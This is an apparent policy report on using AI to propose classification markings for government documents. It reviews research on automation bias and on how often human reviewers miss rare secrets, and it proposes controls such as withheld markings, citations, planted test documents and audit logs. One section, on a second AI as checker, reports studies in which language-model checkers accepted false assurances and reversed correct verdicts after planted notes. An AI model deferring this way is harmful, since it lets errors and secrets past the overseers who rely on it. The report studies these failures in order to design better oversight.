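Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested 14 derivative classifiers, people who mark documents as part of their job (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*). It gave them 24 excerpts of about ten lines each from documents on one weapon system. Two-thirds of the excerpts were classified. Half of all the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with an incorrect one and a quarter with none. Compared with having no suggestion, correct suggestions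 made people better at telling classified text from unclassified text, and incorrect ones made them worse.

Wrong "Unclassified" suggestions lowered accuracy the most when they came with an explanation, which listed key terms, highlighted them in the text and showed a score below 0.5. Accuracy on classified excerpts was then 25% lower than with no suggestion. Sandia withheld the actual accuracy figures for security reasons, so the drop could be from 80% to 60% or from 40% to 30%. Wrong "Unclassified" suggestions without an explanation had no significant effect.

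This casts doubt on the expectation that explanations help people catch errors. Highlights with reasons, like those in the ARLIS tools, could still work well when the software has found something, because the reviewer can check the passage. But when the software has missed a secret, highlights elsewhere on the page may make the whole text look already checked.

In a second experiment, seven derivative classifiers worked with complete documents of up to 113 pages and an interactive classification guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and reduced the time they needed by 42%. With wrong suggestions, accuracy was 14% higher than with no suggestion, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 85% lower to 113% higher, so serious harm is still possible. Full documents and a guide may protect people from a machine's mistakes, but the experiment was too small to establish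 that.

The specialists were also more confident when they accepted a wrong "Unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. An agency therefore couldn't find the dangerous errors just by rechecking the documents its reviewers felt unsure about.

### Why rare secrets are easy to miss

Sensitive documents made up a quarter of each batch in the Glasgow study and two-thirds of the excerpts in the Sandia study. They are much rarer among records that a good classifier has recommended for release, and people are worse at finding rare things, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

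*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experience doesn't prevent the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work than in the session, where half the cases had cancer. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, airport security staff are susceptible too.

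Stites and colleagues apply the idea to classified documents. As classifiers improve, their mistakes become rarer, so people may become more likely to miss them. In the 100,000-record example, one record in 50 is sensitive before classification, compared with one in about 1,600 among the records the classifier releases. If the documents average 500 words and someone reads at the speed Glasgow participants reached with the medium classifier, reading all the released records would take about 3,000 hours, and a sensitive one would come up about every 50 hours. Of the records the classifier flags, 40% are sensitive, so people should be much better at checking flagged records than released ones.

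A better classifier can still be worthwhile even if the reviewer becomes bored and catches a smaller share of its mistakes. If it misses only ten secrets instead of 60, and the reviewer catches 40% of them instead of 80%, six secrets get through instead of 12. But it would be wrong to assume that the reviewer catches 80% in both cases.

None of these studies measured the prevalence effect on classified documents, and most of the evidence comes from people searching images. Reading is different because a secret may depend on the meaning of a whole paragraph, so a reader can't find it at a glance. This could make the effect weaker or stronger. The rarity is comparable, though. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes targets in cancer screening and airport baggage as well below 1% of cases, and the figure in the example's release group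 is 0.06%.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. It interrupted the normal work with short periods in which targets were common and people were given feedback, but it also increased false alarms. An agency therefore shouldn't assume adding a second reviewer will solve the problem.

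### When people trust a machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. The prevalence effect, in which people miss targets because they are rare, can occur without a machine, but a very accurate classifier can cause both. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

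The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. An office that makes reviewers fill in a form to overrule a marking, but lets them accept it with one click, encourages them to leave mistakes uncorrected.

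Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and three other studies of that kind found only weak effects. Many of the studies with stronger effects used paid online workers, who knew little about the task and had no stake in the result. An experienced reviewer who could lose a clearance over a leak has much better reasons to pay attention. But that reviewer may also have several hundred documents to finish by a deadline, and experiments without that time pressure may make people look more careful than they are at work.

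Reviewers' experience with AI may also affect how well they catch its mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among people who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described. A short introductory course could therefore make staff trust AI more without making them better at judging it.

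Kahn and colleagues later gave the same experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This suggests that training can help, but it doesn't prove that training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and people who choose a military career may already differ from other people.

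People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. In document review, this sort of distrust would mostly cause needless secrecy. If a reviewer wrongly overruled even 2% of the correct releases in the 100,000-record example, about 1,900 harmless records would stay closed. The reviewer might also catch 48 secrets, and an agency would have to decide whether that justified withholding the harmless records.

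### Could a human check make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people can't reliably prevent the harm a flawed algorithm does, so requiring them to supervise it creates a false sense of security. He thinks the requirement can do harm because it makes the algorithm look acceptable, reduces scrutiny of it and helps the agency using it avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

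An agency with an automated programme might answer doubts about its classifier by saying that a person approves every marking. If nobody has measured how many errors that person catches, the approval is little evidence that the system is safe. Relying on reviewers may even lead the agency to accept a worse classifier than it would use without them.

Green's argument also applies to people who want a named official mainly so that investigators have someone to question. A reviewer who had no realistic chance of spotting the error could take the blame for a system that someone more senior chose.

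But Green's premise is too broad for document review. The Sandia specialists may have coped with wrong suggestions when they had the full document and the guide, and experts in several other studies showed little or no automation bias. The unaided participants in Glasgow missed two-thirds of the sensitive documents, so rejecting the classifier and relying on them would have been the worst choice. Green's argument is strongest as a demand for evidence. An agency that relies on human review to justify an otherwise risky system should first show how many of the system's mistakes its reviewers catch.

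### Using a second AI as the checker

Recent experiments suggest that language models, like human reviewers, defer to what they are told. A second AI system may therefore not be a better checker, even though it doesn't get bored during long hours of reading.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code and gave them notes from an automated analysis tool. Some notes were true, but others falsely described a necessary safety check as present or missing. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and corrected code and 11 model configurations from four suppliers.

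False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that the models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and true notes barely improved it. After a false alarm, a model often searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. After a false assurance, it was much less likely to dispute the note. The readers in Glasgow may have behaved similarly when they slowed down for warnings and sped up for all-clears.

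The most dangerous output from a first classifier is a false assurance that a document contains nothing sensitive. If models treat documents like code, a second model that sees this assurance may accept it.

Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably solve the problem, and even the best one, which worked in early tests, failed on new examples. Liu and Gao had more success when they had the model verify each of the tool's claims in a separate step and then showed it which ones had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. The gain for another model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

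Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested AI judges that could run programs, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI had completed a task. When the researchers added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, the judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts. They reversed about 10% even when the note was a casual remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work.

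In most of these reversals by the two Claude models tested, the model had gathered the right evidence and stated the right conclusion before changing its verdict to match the note. Both models also changed correct verdicts more often after longer investigations, so telling them to look harder might not help. For one model, a one-line instruction to distrust earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful reversals, in which the note led the model to correct its own mistake, from 30% to 12%.

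Brown and colleagues found that a false report of failure usually had more effect than a false report of success, but Liu and Gao found the opposite with code. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of note. A model can look for a particular safety check in a few lines of code, but it can't as easily disprove an expert's general statement that some requirements were unmet. Neither study tested secret documents, so it isn't clear whether a second model would be more likely to approve a bad release or to block a good one.

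In either case, the second model will probably work better if it never sees the first model's answer, because then it can't defer to it. But hiding the answer doesn't make the two models' mistakes independent. If both learned from the same reviewers' decisions, they may both miss the kinds of secrets those reviewers usually missed.

Suppose an agency runs a second classifier, as accurate as the first, on the 95,120 records in the release group. If its mistakes are independent of the first's, it finds about 58 of the 60 secrets and wrongly flags about 2,850 harmless records. Staff then read the roughly 7,800 records that the two classifiers flagged, still far fewer than 100,000. But if both classifiers are bound to miss the same 30 secrets, the second finds only 29 of the 60, and 31 get through.

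Using a different model for the second check may help, as it did in the company tests described earlier. A second AI can change which documents people read and what share of them contain a secret, but people still have to judge the ones it flags.

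## Controls that keep a machine's suggestion from passing as an official decision

People gradually come to mistake a machine's suggestion for an official decision. First the assistant writes a classification marking in the official format, and readers can't see the basis for it. Then a reviewer approves it without much thought, and colleagues copy it into other documents. By the time somebody notices the error, nobody knows where it came from. An agency can interrupt every step, but each needs its own control, and the evidence for some controls is much better than for others.

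### Withholding the marking

Software can give every paragraph the assistant writes the status "proposed" and print no classification marking until a named person compares the paragraph with its sources and changes the status to "adopted". The marking then appears with that person's name, as the 2009 order requires for derivative markings. If no source or guide covers the paragraph, only an official with original classification authority can change the status.

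The text still needs protection while it awaits review. In the port example, the software would treat the draft as Secret because the assistant read a Secret assessment, and the top of the page would read "Unreviewed AI draft: protect as Secret". A reader would know how to handle the page and that nobody has classified it. The order already requires employees without classification authority to protect new material in this way.

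The field has to stay attached to the paragraph when someone copies from it. Otherwise a colleague who copies the number of dry docks into a briefing, as in the earlier example, will lose the field. Within one document system, software can attach the field to copied text. When somebody pastes the text into a program that doesn't support the field, the software can add the words "AI draft, unreviewed", but anyone can delete those words or retype the sentence without them.

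The main drawback is the staff time required, which tempts people to adopt markings in bulk. If an analyst can adopt the markings on 40 paragraphs with one click, the agency ends up with names attached to paragraphs nobody has read. The software could require a separate decision on each paragraph, though busy people will resent that. None of the experiments described below tested a status field, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how errors spread.

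A status field is useless if the assistant can change it. The assistant should therefore have its own account, which can read permitted files and suggest labels but can't change labels, statuses or permissions. GitLab's *The Pentagon wants to know who checks code when AI writes it* describes a similar arrangement for programmers. An AI agent acts through an account tied to the developer who started it, so the log shows who it was working for. It can propose a change to a program but can't add it without approval from people the organisation has designated. GitLab sells this product, so its description is only an illustration.

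An agency might make one exception and let software raise, but never lower, the temporary protection on a draft. Some drafts would then be overprotected. Engineers can test this control by signing in with the assistant's account and trying to change a label. The control doesn't help when a person accepts a bad suggestion.

### A working model from software

Since 8 September 2026, the Department of War (the Pentagon) has treated AI-generated code as "unverified input" under its Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026). Developers remain fully accountable for the code, which must pass the same or similar reviews and security tests as code people write by hand. At a minimum, a person must approve AI-generated changes to anything on which security or safety depends. Each project must also record the models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test the software.

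Much of the instruction would suit classification markings, although it doesn't cover them. An agency could treat every AI-written marking as unverified input, hold the person who adopts it accountable, and record the model and the version of the guide used to produce it.

In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, says teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production. This is one official's figure, and it doesn't show how many faults remain in the other 30%.

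The comparison fails in one important respect, because programmers can test code by running it. A team can try a new function on thousands of inputs overnight and compare the results with a specification, but the only way to test whether a paragraph is Secret is to ask another person, who may disagree. A paragraph marked too high is also harder to notice than a program that crashes, so it stays in the archive. And once an adversary has read a document, nobody can make it secret again, whereas engineers can restore last week's version of a program.

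Software can test only the formal parts of a marking, such as whether the guide entry it relies on exists. The instruction's risk-based approach is also harder to apply to documents. A developer usually knows which part of a program checks passwords, so the team can reserve human approval for that part, but with documents most of the task is working out which ones are dangerous.

Written rules also need people or software to enforce them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Officials on four projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Those principles came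 in a memo, which has less force than an instruction. Software can enforce a status field even if staff haven't read the memo.

### Citing the guide and the source

A reviewer who sees only the word "Secret" has to repeat the whole analysis or take the marking on trust. The assistant should show the guide entry it relied on and the source passage that the entry covers. Without them, a marking can look well founded because nobody can see its basis.

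Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from an invented AI system. Half the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

| The AI's answer came with | Agreement when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
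|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with the bare wrong answers more often than with the bare right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten percentage points. Adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. An assistant should therefore probably show the reviewer the evidence for its suggested marking without adding an explanation.

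Even with sources alone, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers and opened a source only about 28% of the time. An agency should put the guide entry and the passage on the same screen as the draft, so nobody has to follow a link. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies of 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task without it.

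Ordinary software can check part of each citation before the reviewer sees it. It can confirm that the entry exists in the current guide, that the quoted passage appears word for word in the source, and that the proposed level matches the entry. Liu and Gao recommend this kind of check for tools that examine code, especially when a tool labels something as safe. For documents, citations that support "Unclassified" would need the most care.

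These checks will catch an invented entry but not an irrelevant one. If the assistant cites a real entry on repair capacity to justify a Secret marking on the number of docks, the reviewer has to notice the mismatch. The agency also needs its guides in a form that software can read. Citations can reveal that a secret source exists, so only people allowed to read that source should see them.

### When the guide is silent

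A language model asked for a marking will usually provide one, even if no guide entry applies. The citation check can stop this. If the assistant can't cite a valid guide entry or an existing marked source, the software shows "No guide entry covers this statement" instead of a proposed level, protects the draft, and sends the question to an official authorized to decide.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people respond to plausible but false answers from AI. They report that people have changed their behaviour in response to cues such as an explicit statement that no source data exist, but they think an organisation's AI system is unlikely to produce such a statement on its own. That is a good reason to have ordinary software produce it.

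When the system abstains, more work goes to the few officials who can classify new information, and the order gives agencies 30 days for each case. If the queue grows, managers will be tempted to accept loosely related entries as citations.

Abstention might also lead people to check an assistant's proposals less, because an assistant that sometimes declines to answer may seem more trustworthy when it does answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) offers a design that agencies could use to test this. The researchers varied whether the AI gave advice or displayed only "No advice available" during participants' first six financial decisions, then measured how readily participants accepted advice in two more. A trial with markings should include some wrong advice in the last stage, to show whether people also become less careful.

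### Careful wording and standing warnings

Careful wording can keep readers from mistaking an allegation for a finding, which was the danger in the earlier summary of an inspector's file. Software can flag words such as "shows", "proves" and "violated" for a reviewer, and can require a named source for every claim, though this will make summaries longer and duller. None of the experiments here compared "shows" with "alleges", but attribution is more accurate, and that is enough reason to require it.

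Many organisations rely on a standing disclaimer, such as a line at the foot of every page warning that AI can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used the chatbot's advice on diagnoses.

A standing disclaimer doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. Suppose 3% of an assistant's markings are wrong and all of them carry the same warning. The chance of an error in a marking with a warning is still 3%. If software instead warned about only a tenth of the markings, and those included half the errors, the chance of an error would be 15% with a warning and under 2% without one, so readers would know which markings to check most carefully. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues describe, descriptions of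 where a particular system tends to fail improved error detection. A useful warning might therefore be "This model often marks paragraphs about ports too high".

People also stop noticing messages they see every day. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep its effect for this reason, although theirs worked on one of two tasks. They asked 400 people to solve logic problems from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. The researchers measured reliance with the ratio

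share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed.

A ratio of 1 means that people can't tell good advice from bad. A reminder to verify the information improved the ratio on the logic problems but not on the beans.

Bo and colleagues also tried showing the model's uncertainty by colouring words the model had given a low probability. On the logic problems, people followed bad advice less often, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often, and the ratio between the two didn't improve significantly. A low probability may only mean that the model could have chosen a different word, and a model can give a high probability to every word of a false sentence.

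A disclaimer may increase trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people and found that some took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. This is weak evidence, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so it isn't clear what the ratings measured.

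A disclaimer gives an organisation only limited legal protection. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on awareness neglects the design and working conditions that help cause the bias. For example, a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still click "accept" because 300 documents are due by five o'clock.

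The label "Unreviewed AI draft" has some of the same weaknesses, but it disappears when someone adopts the text, so readers can tell which documents a person has checked. The software also withholds the marking, whether or not anyone reads the label.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

A reviewer who sees the software's proposed marking, such as "Unclassified", before reading the document may look for reasons to agree with it. In decide-first review, the software hides its proposal until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. If the two differ, the reviewer must resolve the conflict or pass the document to someone else.

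Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known brain-teasers. People without help got 33% right, people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49% right, and people who had the chance to answer before consulting it got 67% right. This last group used twice as many prompts in total as the group that had ChatGPT from the start. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment shows that deciding first can help people use good advice, but it doesn't test whether they catch bad advice.

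Evidence is mixed on how to stop people from following bad advice. *AI Watchdog* describes research on single decisions in which requiring people to make their own judgement first, or withholding information, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites an experiment in which three such measures failed when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing the advice, and they still used it poorly. They ended with 46% correct on the logic problems, and would have reached 62% by choosing correctly each time between their own answer and the advice.

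Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined a stricter control in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without AI advice. The researchers simulated this method with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, mostly on medical images, online reviews and misinformation. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22–49% of cases.

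The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, using separate judgements was about 12 points less accurate than giving a person the AI's advice. People who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own judgement 80% of the time, whereas the second person sided against the AI when it was wrong only 47% of the time. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An agency that fears one leaked secret more than many needless restrictions might do better to withhold a document whenever either the person or the AI flags it.

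Any form of decide-first review does little good when the reviewer misses the same secret as the classifier, because there is no disagreement to resolve. If reviewers found a third of the secrets unaided, as the Glasgow participants did, and stood by 80% of those judgements after seeing the classifier's answer, they would catch only 16 of the 60 secrets in the release group of the 100,000-record example. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from very different tasks, but it suggests that the reviewer's skill matters more than the order of the steps.

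Reading without help also takes longer. At the unaided Glasgow speed, reviewing all 95,120 released records would take about 5,200 hours, compared with the earlier estimate of 3,000 with a classifier's help. Reviewers may also dislike working this way. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often found the measures that best reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. An agency could reserve decide-first review for subjects where a leak would do grave harm, such as human sources, and for a random share of everything else.

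### Planting documents with known answers

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by mixing documents with known answers into the normal queue, each with a wrong suggestion from the machine, and counting how many the reviewers correct. This keeps the agency from treating an approval as a check when nobody knows what the reviewer would have noticed.

An agency can estimate how often reviewers catch secrets by planting some in the documents they review. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted secrets, their true catch rate for that kind of document is probably between 71% and 87%.

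Planting more documents might also make secrets easier to notice, because they would be less rare. Adding 900 planted documents to the release group would raise the share of secrets from one in about 1,600 to one in 100. The evidence for this benefit comes from the visual search experiments described earlier, and the effect may not hold for documents.

Somebody has to choose realistic test documents, and reviewers who recognise them as tests will do better than they do on real documents. Secrets that colleagues caught in earlier reviews would probably make better tests than invented ones, but only reviewers allowed to read those secrets can take the test. The software must also keep a hidden tag on every planted document and remove the document before release. Managers should tell staff that the queue contains tests, but not which documents they are.

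### What a clean sample proves

An agency that can't reread all 95,120 released records can reread a random sample of 300. If a share *p* of the records were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so an agency that finds no errors can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the released records are wrong. Statisticians call this the rule of three because, after *n* records are checked without finding an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*.

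One per cent amounts to some 950 records, nearly half the 2,000 secrets in the collection. The sample does rule out a useless classifier, because if the software had released everything, 2% of the releases would be secret and a sample with no secrets would occur only about once in 430 attempts. But the sample can't show whether the classifier missed 60 secrets or several hundred.

If there are 60 misses in the whole group, a sample of 300 records will contain none of them about 83% of the time. Otherwise it will usually contain exactly one, and the agency would estimate about 320 misses in the group, about five times the actual number. The agency would have to read about 4,600 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

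The arithmetic also assumes that the auditors recognise every error in the sample. If they catch 80%, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with as many as nearly 1,200 wrong releases. If they catch only a third, that upper limit rises to about 2,850. An agency therefore needs the results from planted documents to interpret its audit.

The agency can also sample where errors are more likely. Suppose half the 60 misses are among the tenth of released records that the classifier came closest to withholding. A sample of 300 from that tenth has a 61% chance of including at least one miss, compared with 17% for a sample from the whole group. The agency would still need a smaller random sample from the rest, in case the classifier made errors on some subject that weren't close calls.

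### Logs and corrections

When an audit finds an error, the agency must learn how it happened and where it spread. For each marking, a log should record the model and its version, the version of the guide, the passages the model read, its proposal, and the reviewer's first and final decisions. If the error came from a guide entry copied wrongly into a database, staff could use the log to list every other marking that relied on that entry. In the humanities grants case, it took a court order and sworn testimony to establish facts that such a log would have contained.

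The Pentagon already gives similar advice to its programmers. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* recommends recording prompts, outputs and agents' actions, and keeping changes to models and their outputs reversible. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* adds that a team working in a less restricted environment must meet the requirements of the stricter one where its software will run. A summary drafted on an unclassified network for a Secret report would likewise need records that satisfy the Secret network's rules.

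A log is as sensitive as the most restricted passage in it. It also lets managers watch their staff closely, and reviewers who expect punishment for every disagreement with the machine may agree with it to avoid trouble. The log doesn't prevent the first mistake, and this guidance includes no measurements of how much such records help.

To correct an error fully, the agency also needs to know who copied it, and the original document doesn't show that. Software can track copies by giving each paragraph an identifier and recording every copy. When an official corrects the original, the software alerts the owners of the copies, the people who maintain the guide, and the data scientists who may have trained a model on the paragraph.

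The system shouldn't change the markings on the copies itself, because a later document may be marked for another reason. Somebody has to check each copy, which takes time. The list won't include printed pages, retyped sentences or copies on a separate network, though a search for similar wording would find some of those.

### The port summary with all the controls in place

The analyst asks for two pages on repair work at the foreign port. The access filter withholds the informant's report, and the assistant drafts three paragraphs, on the number of dry docks, the yard's repair capacity, and how much of the fleet can be at sea next winter. The page is labeled "Unreviewed AI draft: protect as Secret" and has no official marking, and the assistant can't remove the label or add an official marking.

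The software hides the assistant's proposed markings and asks the analyst to mark the first two paragraphs herself. She marks the number of docks Unclassified because the trade report beside it gives the same number. The assistant has proposed Secret, citing a guide entry on repair capacity. The citation passed the automatic check because the entry exists, but the entry doesn't cover the number of docks, so she keeps her marking. She and the assistant both mark the repair estimate Secret. Her name appears beside the markings on both paragraphs.

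No entry in the classification guide covers the conclusion about the fleet, so the software proposes no marking and refers the paragraph to an official with original classification authority. The analyst needs the summary that afternoon, so she sends it without that paragraph, and her colleague can see who marked the rest.

Suppose instead that she was in a hurry and accepted the assistant's Secret marking on the dock paragraph without much thought. The status field would then show "adopted", and her colleague would have no reason to doubt it. People might copy the paragraph into 30 documents before a member of the public asked how many docks the port has. The reviewer who handled the request would open the log, find the irrelevant guide entry and send the paragraph to someone with the authority to correct it. The owners of all 30 copies would get a notice. Most could remove the marking from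 the paragraph, but an owner who had added the repair estimate to it would have to leave it Secret.
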